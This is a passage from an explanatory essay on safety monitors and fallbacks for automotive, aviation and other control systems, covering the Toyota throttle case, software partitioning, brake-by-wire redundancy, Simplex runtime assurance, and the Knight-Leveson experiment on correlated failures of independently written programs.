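A second chip with its own oscillator, regulator and memory removes the problems in the first four rows, and a second set of sensors helps with the fifth. Extra hardware does not help with the last two, so engineers have tried to reduce them by having separate teams write separate programs. *Reasoning about the Reliability* describes the evidence for this approach as mixed. Industrial experience with such software is positive but takes years to accumulate, while experiments and theoretical models show that separately built channels do not fail independently, though diversity can still help.

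*Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a guide from the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, recommends giving the monitor its own specification, programming language, tools, memory and time base. The separate specification helps most with requirements errors, because a monitor written in a different language from the same specification will still omit any case the specification omits. Whether a different company should write the monitor is a separate question that concerns organisations more than circuits.

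### The Toyota throttle as a test case

Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, the main processor calculates how far to open the throttle valve, which lets air into the engine, and a motor moves the valve. If the motor loses power, springs return the valve to 6.5 degrees, slightly more open than at idle. After drivers reported that their cars accelerated on their own, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause.

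The design that NASA describes does well on the action half of the test. The monitor could cut power to the throttle motor through separate circuitry, and a reset of either processor disabled the motor in hardware. The design was weaker on detection. The monitor compared data that the two processors exchanged every 8 milliseconds over a link with no error checks. It did not repeat the main processor's calculation or run diagnostics on the raw sensor values.

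NASA worked out that, for a failure to get past this monitoring, the main processor would have to open the throttle with the pedal released while still running fuel and ignition normally, resetting its watchdog timer and exchanging normal data with the monitor. Another protection cut the fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute when either pedal sensor showed the pedal released, however far the throttle valve was open. But the main processor ran this protection, so the same failure could also disable it.

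NASA's engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a failure and found none. They also found no car that would reproduce a large, unintended throttle opening. They analysed a case in which two precise electrical faults in the pedal would produce the same signal as a driver pressing it. One defective pedal had the first fault, a short circuit through a tiny filament of tin, but they found no car with both.

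NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers reported, but added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". The US Department of Transportation was firmer, announcing that the two agencies had identified no electronic cause. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a product safety research firm, objected that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how the agencies reached their conclusions.

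### What the plaintiffs' expert found

In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists the plaintiffs as Jean Bookout and the representatives of Barbara Schwarz, who had died. Their software expert, Michael Barr, had worked on Toyota's source code with his team for about 18 months, compared with four months for NASA's software study.

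Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, divide the main processor's software into 24 tasks, small programs that are all meant to keep running. One of them, which he calls Task X, read the accelerator pedal, calculated the throttle command, and contained all five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described. A corrupted bit in the operating system's list of tasks could stop Task X. A different task would then keep driving the throttle motor with the last command it had received, and the fail-safes would no longer work. The protections on the main processor clearly fail the separation test, because one fault removes both the control and the checks on it.

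According to Barr, the watchdog did not help because a routine driven by a hardware timer reset it, and that routine kept running even when most of the tasks had died. This conflicts with NASA's description, in which the lowest-priority task reset the watchdog. That design would at least have caught an overloaded processor.

The remaining safeguard, the monitor chip, was physically separate and still running, but Barr says its three main checks were useless once Task X had died because they no longer had any information about what the driver wanted. A fourth check compared how the two processors registered the brake pedal, but it acted only if the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X had died. In one test, a car with a dead Task X accelerated from a cruise-control setting of 68 mph (109 km/h) to more than 90 mph (145 km/h) over 30 seconds, and no fail-safe acted. In another,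 the driver already had a foot on the brake when the task died, and the check acted only when the driver took the foot off completely.

Barr's slides also list what happened when testers stopped each of the 24 tasks. In 15 cases, at least one vehicle test ended with no detection. The most important of these is Task X. Eight others are less serious because each task switches the spark on or off in a single cylinder, and losing one would more likely weaken the engine than make it race.

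He proposed that the monitor chip reset the engine computer if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. The chip already had the necessary inputs and enough spare capacity, so he estimated the extra cost per car at zero. NASA had found that pressing the brake closed the throttle in some tests, and it called this a broad defence against unintended engine power from any cause, electronic or mechanical. Koopman mentions a throttle system from Delphi, a car-parts supplier, in which the second processor reads the sensors and switches independently. Toyota's monitor had the hardware that Koopman's first rule requires, but it did not make its own check of the driver's actions.

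Toyota could not have found the gap by reading the monitor's code. One of its engineers testified that the company did not receive the code or review its design. NASA did not receive the code either, but Barr's team did and identified the supplier Denso as its source.

### What remains contested

NASA reports that hardware in the processors detected and corrected memory errors. Barr says that the main processor of the 2005 Camry had no such protection, that Toyota had told NASA otherwise, and that Toyota had also left some critical variables without a backup copy. The stack, a part of memory, can overflow and corrupt the data next to it. Barr calculated that it could be 94 percent full in the worst case, while Toyota had told NASA 41 percent. If Barr is right, NASA assumed protections that were missing when it searched for a path to failure. Toyota's expert disputed Barr's conclusions, but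 Barr says the expert left most of the detailed findings unanswered.

Whether a dead task caused the crash is a separate question. Barr concedes in his slides that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and he blames a design that kept no record of software failures. He argued that the death of Task X was more likely than not. His theory also requires that the driver was already pressing the brake when the task died and never fully released it afterwards, because otherwise the brake check would have cut the throttle. Barr answered that many drivers do not fully release the brakes when they pump them, which is plausible but does not show what happened in this car.

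Belt (2014), in *Comparison of Two Electronic Theories of Sudden Acceleration*, instead attributes sudden acceleration to voltage spikes on the battery supply line. He accepts that dead tasks could explain long accelerations but argues that only the spikes explain short lunges and surges. If he is right, the spikes might also affect a second processor on the same supply. NASA's interference tests offer little support for his theory. Its engineers exposed six cars to levels well above those used for certification, and the throttle opened only when they fed a large signal directly onto both pedal-sensor wires at once.

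The courts did not settle the engineering questions. Toyota lost the Oklahoma verdict on 24 October (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*) and settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, according to a post that Benjaminson (2014) republished. In a federal case about another 2005 Camry, the judge admitted many of the experts' opinions in part but excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because it was testable and nobody had tested it, according to the summary in Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices, & Products* (2013).

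NASA and Barr both describe a monitor that would not stop a main processor that held the throttle open while communicating normally. That gap in detection matters for monitor design even if the failure never happened on the road, although the verdict depends on whether it did.

### One chip instead of two

A second chip adds cost and takes up space in every car, so manufacturers are under pressure to use fewer chips. WABCO Westinghouse faced this pressure in the 1970s. Toyota's engine computer for the four-cylinder Camry went from three main chips to two in 2004, as manufacturers learned to fit more circuits on each. A monitor that runs on the controller's own chip costs almost nothing extra and can read the controller's data without additional wiring.

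Car-industry rules allow programs with different safety grades to run together under certain conditions. AUTOSAR (2023), an industry partnership that publishes a common software platform for vehicle computers, summarises the relevant rule in ISO 26262. The manufacturer must either develop all the programs to the highest grade or ensure "freedom from interference", meaning that a fault in a lower-graded program cannot disturb a higher-graded one. This can save a lot of work, because a manufacturer can develop a small monitor to grade D and the large antilock program to a lower grade, provided the two are sufficiently independent. Microchip's *System Design Approach* quotes the standard's phrase as "with sufficient independence", which is a looser requirement than the separation test.

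AUTOSAR groups interference into four types and has a mechanism for each:

- Memory: one program writes into another's data. The operating system puts programs in separate memory partitions, and code in one partition cannot modify another.
- Timing: one program takes too long and delays another. A watchdog and limits on running time are meant to catch this.
- Execution: a program skips steps or runs them in the wrong order, which a separate check of the sequence can detect.
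- Exchange of information: a message between programs arrives late or corrupted. Extra data in each message lets the receiver notice, a protection that the link between Toyota's two processors lacked.

Partitioning can also satisfy the action half of the test. Risknowlogy sketches a pump controller in which memory protection lets only the monitor's program write to the output that allows the pump to run, so the main program cannot override the monitor. If the monitor stalls, a watchdog expires and the hardware switches the pump off. An antilock version would give the monitor sole control of the power to the valves.

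Partitioning does not fully separate a monitor from the controller it watches. AUTOSAR allows "trusted" programs to run with the protections switched off and with unrestricted access to memory, so a trusted controller could overwrite its monitor. Partitioning also assumes that the microcontroller works. AUTOSAR adds tests of the processor core and memory for this reason, but a damaged chip might run those tests incorrectly. Partitions cannot protect against a clock or power supply fault that affects the whole chip, and AUTOSAR warns that engineers can still build unsafe systems with its mechanisms.

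The argument for using one chip is stronger for antilock brakes than for many other systems. Most of the ways a chip can die leave its outputs off, which is the safe state. A simple timer outside the chip, with its own clock and its own switch for the valve current, would deal with a chip that freezes with an output on. The remaining danger is that a failing chip could hold a valve open, defeat the partition and still send the timer its pulses. A separate monitor chip guards against this failure, but the Toyota record doesn't show how often it happens.

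In the Toyota case, Barr's complaint about the main processor was that no barrier separated throttle control from the fail-safes. Partitioning would have contained a stray write, as long as the operating system's task list was also protected. Toyota did include a second chip, but by Barr's account it failed because of the information it had. A monitor on the main chip with its own reading of both pedals might have caught more.

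### Brakes on a central computer

Manufacturers have begun to move braking out of its own control unit. *Architecting Safety-Critical Systems for AI-Enabled Software-Defined Vehicles* (Srinivasaraghavan, 2026) describes vehicles that run braking and other motion control on the same central computers as AI programs. This undermines the assumption in older safety cases that the brake program runs alone on a fixed control unit with simple, predictable timing.

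Much of the separation had come from having a dedicated box. On a central computer, Srinivasaraghavan replaces the box with a "safety island", a small protected processor within the larger computer that runs the critical functions. The critical parts also have separate power domains, so that one supply fault does not reach all of them, and hardware partitions keep other programs out. The proposed design still has two brake controllers, two low-voltage power networks and an electric actuator at each wheel with some intelligence of its own, so it is less centralised than it first sounds.

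Timing becomes a larger part of the problem because an AI program that saturates the shared memory can delay the brake program without writing a wrong value. Srinivasaraghavan proposes timing contracts, which set fixed upper bounds on how long a message may take, how much that time may vary and how quickly a backup must take over. If the fault tolerant time interval is 150 milliseconds and a congested computer delays the monitor by 50 milliseconds, a third of the interval has passed before any check begins.

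The framework is a proposal with one case study, and it does not show how such a computer behaves over years in traffic. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System on a high-performance system-on-chip hardware* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis with the truck maker Volvo Group, takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. It describes two emergency-stop channels that run on two different types of processor on one development board. Using different processors reduces the chance that one design error disables both channels, but damage to the board could still do so.

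An inspector can check that two chips are separate by tracing the wires on a circuit board. But partitions depend partly on configuration, and the maker of a software-defined vehicle expects to update its software for years. An update could give the brake controller write access to the monitor's memory without changing the wiring, so engineers would have to repeat the separation test after every release.

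## What happens after the monitor shuts the controller off?

When an antilock monitor cuts the current to the valves, the driver still has the base brakes, a dashboard lamp lights, and no other computer has to take over. Few machines have a fallback this good. For machines without one, engineers have to build a fallback and make sure the switch happens while the fallback can still help.

### What the driver loses

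The driver loses the antilock function and often others that use the same valves. A monitor that cuts the power to all the valves also disables stability control and traction control, which brakes a driven wheel when it loses grip and spins. Ellims cites a study of Danish accidents from 2004 to 2011, which found that stability control reduces the risk of a single-vehicle injury accident by 31 percent. Losing it raises that risk by about 45 percent (1 / 0.69), unless the driver takes more care. The added risk is significant if the owner ignores the lamp for a year, but small on the drive to a garage.

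Becker and colleagues accept the risk that a car without stability control may slide in a bend where the system would have corrected it. A malfunctioning system, however, may brake one wheel and turn a car that was going straight. They suggest that losing stability control may be preferable, partly because a driver who knows it is off can drive more cautiously.

The electronic balance between front and rear brakes is a less obvious loss. A car's weight shifts forward in a stop, so the rear brakes need less pressure than the front ones. Older cars limit the rear pressure with a mechanical valve, but in many newer cars the antilock unit does this in software by closing the rear inlet valves early. When that unit loses power, the rear brakes receive the full pedal pressure, and in a hard stop the rear wheels can lock first and make the car spin. The American trucks of the 1970s had a similar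 weakness, because their strong front brakes relied on the antilock device.

Becker and colleagues require that losing the electronics not interfere with the mechanical path from the pedal to the brakes. A car that has lost its brake balance still meets this requirement as worded, because the path is intact. Their list of safe states also has no entry for the balance function. Anyone who wants to rely on the base brakes therefore has to test how the car behaves in a hard stop with the unit unpowered.

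### How much to switch off

Cutting all the power is the simplest response, but it also removes functions that still work. Becker and colleagues list six possible safe states.

| Safe state | What the system gives up | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traction control | Fault in traction control or its sensors |
| 2 | Stability control | Fault in stability control or its sensors |
| 3 | Antilock function | Fault in the antilock function or its sensors |
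| 4 | Part of the electronics' authority over brake torque | Fault in one brake pedal sensor |
| 5 | All electronic functions, leaving the mechanical service brake | Serious hardware fault, control unit fault or low supply voltage |
| 6 | Extra functions that use the brakes, such as automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control | Communication fault, or a fault in the logic that chooses between competing requests |

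States 1 to 3 rely on the control unit to disable one function and run the others correctly, so they suit a fault outside the processor, such as a broken sensor. Even then, a failed wheel-speed sensor affects all three functions, because all three use its signal. A faulty processor can't be relied on to disable one function without affecting the others, so a control unit fault leads to state 5. A simple monitor with a single power switch can only put the system in state 5.

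Shutting the controller off too readily is also a hazard. Two of the study's safety goals, both of grade D, the highest, require the manufacturer to prevent or minimise incorrect disabling of the antilock function.

To leave a safe state, the system has to reset and pass its power-on self-test. Ellims points out that some failures, including stuck valves and some processor or software errors, are detectable only during operation. A car whose antilock program failed on the way to work may therefore pass the test and set off for home with antilock braking enabled.

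The study also proposes warning lamps. An amber lamp means that a dangerous failure is possible but only moderately likely, and a red one means that it is very likely or has already happened. The study is inconsistent about which colour to use, since its section on warnings gives state 5 an amber lamp but three of the detailed requirements give it a red one. State 6 has the same problem in reverse. Drivers tend to treat a red lamp as a reason to stop and an amber one as a reason to book a repair, so amber seems right for a car whose base brakes are stable. A car that has lost its front-rear balance should have a red lamp, and many manufacturers light the red brake lamp in that case.

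### Halting an action and taking it back

Cutting the current closes the valve within milliseconds, which stops the release, and brake pressure soon returns. Later braking cannot recover the road that the car has already used up. The antilock monitor can still act after the fact because a short release, which is part of every antilock cycle, usually does little harm.

Some actions can keep causing harm after the monitor shuts the controller off. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient is a controller that nobody can verify, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A monitor that detected an overdose and stopped the pump would prevent the next dose, but the drug already in the blood would keep acting. Staff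 could give an antidote, but that has its own delay and risks. The check has to come before the dose, so these pumps usually cap each dose and enforce a wait between doses.

The important number for an antilock monitor is how long a fault lasts before the switch opens, while for the pump it is how much harm a single approved dose can do. A monitor that watches for bad results is enough only if the first one is tolerable.

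### When there are no base brakes

Fail-silent design works only if something else can stop the car. Brake-by-wire replaces the direct connection between the pedal and the brakes with electrical signals. Many such systems keep a backup. Panjiang's *Intelligent Chassis Technology (13)* describes the electro-hydraulic type, currently the mainstream solution, as having a hydraulic one. In a fully electromechanical system, a motor at each wheel presses the pads against the disc and the pedal is only a sensor. A monitor that cut power to the whole system would leave the car without service brakes.

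Ellims sees a related difficulty with complex functions that use radar and cameras, because it may be dangerous for them to fail silently. The alternative is a fail-operational design, which keeps the function going after a fault, usually by duplicating parts. Srinivasaraghavan's proposed system does this with paired brake controllers and power networks.

Duplicating the controller makes monitoring harder. An antilock monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, because its response is the same whatever the cause. In a fail-operational system, the monitor has to identify which part is wrong, or it may shut down the healthy controller and leave the faulty one running. Comparing two controllers shows that they disagree, but not which one is at fault. Designers can add a third controller, so that two can outvote a faulty one. Or they can give each of the two controllers its own monitor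 and make each controller-monitor pair fail-silent, so that one pair keeps running when the other stops.

How much braking survives depends on how the designer divides the parts. Take the same stop as in the earlier examples, from 30 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared, with the front brakes supplying 75 percent of the force. If the remaining tyres cannot make up for a lost brake, the distances are:

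| What fails | Braking left | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 56 m |
| One front actuator | 62.5% | 90 m |
| A power network that feeds one front and one rear brake | 50% | 113 m |
| A power network that feeds both front brakes | 25% | 225 m |

The two network failures involve the same number of parts, but one makes the stop twice as long as the other does. Designers of hydraulic brakes learned this long ago, and many cars have two fluid circuits, each serving one front wheel and the diagonally opposite rear wheel.

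An electric car has another backup: its drive motor can slow the car by working as a generator. In a doctoral thesis on electromechanical brakes, Schrade studies this braking and the use of the motor's control unit as a backup for a failed brake control unit. The most promising arrangement depends on the motor's performance and on whether the car has one driven axle or two. A motor on the rear axle alone would be a weak substitute for the front brakes, because the rear wheels carry less weight during a stop.

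Fail-operational brakes can survive only a limited number of faults. After the first one, the car has less reserve, so the designer may limit its speed or prevent a new journey until a mechanic has repaired it. The usual target for random hardware faults at grade D is fewer than ten dangerous failures per billion hours. Ten million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, accumulate three billion hours, so brakes that only just met the target would fail dangerously about 30 times a year across that fleet.

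### A simple backup for a complex controller

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the Simplex architecture, a general way to provide a fallback. It combines a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified, a simpler, verified backup controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, treats Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" as a general technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

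Sha illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast, complicated sorting program may contain errors, so the surrounding software lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A verified check then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. An error in the fast program does no harm because the check runs while the result is still inside the computer.

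Physical control is harder because there is often no quick test for whether a command is correct. Sha proposes a weaker test, which lets the system carry out a command of unknown quality as long as the backup could still recover from the resulting state. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

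*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes Simplex as one of a family of runtime assurance methods, which check a controller's commands while the system is running and change those that are unsafe. Some of these methods adjust the command as little as possible, whereas Simplex switches to the backup.

The rule needs a few symbols. Let x be the current state of the system, u_c the complex controller's command and u_b(x) the backup's command in that state. F(x, u) is the state that follows one time step later if the system carries out command u. Let A be the set of allowed states, such as all those in which a car has not hit anything. S is the smaller set of recoverable states, the ones from which the backup can keep the system inside A from then on. The decision module applies

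u = u_c if F(x, u_c) is in S

u = u_b(x) otherwise

Suppose the system starts in S. If the module accepts the controller's command, the next state is in S, because the module has just checked that it would be. If the module rejects the command, the backup acts, and the next state is in S because the backup can keep the system safe from any state in S. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never leaves S.

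The argument holds for any complex controller, including a human pilot, an experimental program or a learned controller, so the controller's makers can change it without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against relying on runtime assurance without any confidence in the controller itself.

### A car approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in A, but it is not in S, because no brake can stop it in time.

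Let d be the distance to the wall, v the car's speed, b the braking rate of the backup and τ the delay before the backup's brakes take hold. The car covers vτ during the delay and v² / 2b while braking, so it is recoverable if

d ≥ vτ + v² / 2b

Hobbs and colleagues work out the version without a delay, in which the highest safe speed at distance d is √(2bd).

In this example, b is 8 metres per second squared, τ is 0.2 seconds, and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. The car is moving at 30 metres per second, 68 metres from the wall, and a faulty controller keeps ordering it to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.

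1. The module calculates where the first command would lead. After 0.1 seconds the car would be 64.99 metres from the wall at 30.2 metres per second. From there it needs 6.04 + 57.00 = 63.04 metres to stop. The distance is sufficient, so the module accepts the command, although accelerating towards a wall is plainly a bad idea.
2. The controller repeats the order. After another 0.1 seconds the car would be 61.96 metres away at 30.4 metres per second, and it would need 63.84 metres to stop. The module rejects the command and the backup takes over.
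3. The car is still at the state that the module approved in the first step, so it needs 63.04 metres and has 64.99. It stops just under 2 metres from the wall.

The calculation assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the last command to accelerate stays in force for those 0.2 seconds, the car stops only 0.4 metres from the wall. The designer has to allow for the worst command that could persist during the delay, and a stronger engine would need a larger allowance.

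The braking rate matters even more. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared, the same car switches to its backup at the same point and hits the wall at about 21 metres per second (76 km/h). The decision module followed its rule correctly, but the set S was wrong. If the designer instead assumes ice, where the brakes achieve 1 metre per second squared, the car will brake for a wall 456 metres away even on a dry road. The inventors of Rockwell's timer had the same problem, because their monitor could not measure friction either.

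The same model shows how much time an antilock monitor has. A car can lose its brakes for at most t = (d − v² / 2b) / v seconds and still stop in the distance available. With 75 metres available at 30 metres per second, t is about 0.6 seconds. With 60 metres it is about 0.1 seconds, too short for a monitor that waits 0.2 seconds. An antilock monitor does not measure the distance to an obstacle, so its designers have to choose one time limit for both cases.

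### Finding the recoverable set

S is easy to work out for the wall because one formula describes it. In general, working out this set is the hard part of Simplex, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of the backup's recoverable region as the constraint on the switching rule.

Engineers can calculate S in advance and store it, which makes the check fast. For a complicated system, however, the calculation may be intractable, and the methods that do work tend to give a set much smaller than the true one, so the decision module takes over when it doesn't need to. The module can instead simulate the backup from the predicted next state each time and check that the simulated path stays in A and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that this handles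 changing surroundings better, but the forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they run.

If the obstacle is another moving car, one simulated path is not enough. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes a module that calculates all the positions the vehicle and its opponents could reach over a short time. The module switches to the safety controller if the vehicle's possible positions overlap an obstacle or an opponent's possible positions.

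A decision module can also work without predicting the next state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks S by the most the state could change in one time step and switches as soon as the current state leaves the smaller set. In the wall example, the spare distance falls by about 3.8 metres in the first step. A module that switched whenever the spare distance was less than 4 metres would have made the same decisions.

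Another advantage of the simulation method is that the backup doesn't always have to find a safe path. If it can't find a new one, the system can follow the last path that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that an unverified program can propose the paths, provided that a verified one checks them. The proof of safety then depends on the checker and its forecasting model rather than on the backup.

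After the monitor shuts the controller off, the checker and whatever carries out the last safe path still have to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly. Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software do not corrupt the simple component or the software around it, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. The first condition is close to the separation test for monitors, and Toyota's main processor, as Barr describes it, would have failed it.

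Later designs separate the two controllers less strictly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant that sends limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

### Handing control back

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control. In an unlatched design, the complex controller resumes as soon as its commands pass the check again. In the wall example, the faulty controller would accelerate once the backup had gained a few metres, the backup would brake again, and the car would jerk towards the wall. This rapid switching, known as chattering, can wear out the actuators. A latched design stays with the backup until some condition is met, such as a reset by a human operator. The antilock controllers that Becker and colleagues describe are latched, since they need a reset and a successful self-test.

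The F-16 fighter uses an approach between these two. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety margin, would meet the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues recount how, in May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Stopping the controller would have achieved nothing in this case, because the pilot had already stopped flying and the aircraft needed a manoeuvre. This single success does not show how often the system fails.

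The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not start a manoeuvre if a part it depends on has failed, so the pilot stays in charge. In this respect the backup is fail-silent too. Pilots can also turn the system off, and during a study of it one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

To find out when an intervention would count as unnecessary, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used these flights to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. The system can wait that long because its recovery manoeuvre is known in advance.

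## How much safety does a monitor add?

A good fallback helps only if the monitor triggers it in time. A monitor makes a system safer by stopping dangerous failures and less safe by causing nuisance trips. The simplest estimate of the gain multiplies the controller's failure rate by the monitor's, which assumes that the two fail independently. Suppose an antilock controller fails dangerously on 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act correctly to prevent harm, and the monitor would miss a failure on 1 in 200 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on 1 demand in 200,000.

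### Hard cases are hard for both

This calculation is usually too optimistic, because some demands are harder than others. Say that 1 percent of stops are hard, with patchy ice or a step in the road. The controller copes with every easy stop but fails in a tenth of the hard ones, which makes 1 in 1,000 overall. The monitor also copes with every easy stop but misses failures in half of the hard ones, which makes 1 in 200 overall. Both then fail on

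0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

of all stops, or 1 in 2,000. That is a hundred times worse than the multiplication suggested, even though nothing links the two failures within the hard stops. When the controller has failed, the stop was certainly a hard one, and the monitor is at its weakest there.

Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two complex channels:

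P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates of the two channels, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing on a particular kind of demand. The covariance measures how far those chances rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.000495, which accounts for 99 percent of the joint failures. It could be negative if the monitor were strongest where the controller was weakest, and the two would then fail together less often than p_A × p_B. But engineers rarely know the covariance and have no easy way to estimate it.

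### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known evidence that separate programs fail together comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Its supporters expected the programs' mistakes to be unrelated. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and a lasting difference between their outputs disconnected the system. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair of programs, and its signals turned red when the two disagreed.

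Knight and Leveson tested the expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. The programs read simulated radar data and used 15 conditions to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure on a case if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong.

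Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer in 99 percent of cases. On average, a program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Failures were strongly linked in some pairs of programs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs, written at the opposite end of the country, failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than 1 case in 1,000 overall, so chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.3 cases.

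About half of the faults the researchers found affected two or more programs, and some were ordinary misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but missed one of the possible orders of the points. The specification did not cause either mistake. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several errors that others had made.

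Separate programs still helped. Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.00004 for a three-program voting system, compared with 0.0007 for a single program, an improvement of about 18 times. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been roughly 600 times, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the benefit by a factor of more than 30.

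### The dispute over the experiment

The loudest critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had used a casual process and classroom programmers, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own study of six programs had produced different results. It found only one identical pair among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance.

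In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the Los Angeles study never tested for independence, and that two different faults can cause failures on the same input. The study's 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Knight and Leveson had kept their own specification short for that reason. As for quality, the published failure rates of the earlier Los Angeles experiments were far worse than theirs.

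The critics had better grounds for objecting to the scale. The programs ran to a few hundred lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications. But the critics offered no measurements showing that a stricter process would remove the correlation. A NASA-led project then produced 20 programs with a method close to the critics' own and ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, it reached the same conclusion as theirs. They are not neutral, but Knight and Kelly both co-wrote the published study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

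Testing cannot show how much safety a monitor adds at the failure rates that matter most. Regulators expect a critical system in an airliner to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours (114,000 years). Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent in this range, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

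Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. Anyone who relies on a vote among these versions has to measure how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did.

Their experiment applies most directly to designs like the two-computer brake controller, where both channels do the same job. A monitor does a smaller job, which allows a different argument.

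### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could claim that it was free of errors. Its target was to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

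Littlewood and Rushby build on this difference. They call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates, and they ask for the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
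2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design, the same on easy demands as on hard ones. Knowing it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

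P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

Hard cases no longer make the multiplication invalid, because p_B does not depend on the demand. The monitor in the first example missed failures in half of the hard stops, so it is certainly imperfect. Its p_B is therefore 1, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true figure was 1 in 2,000, which is within the bound.

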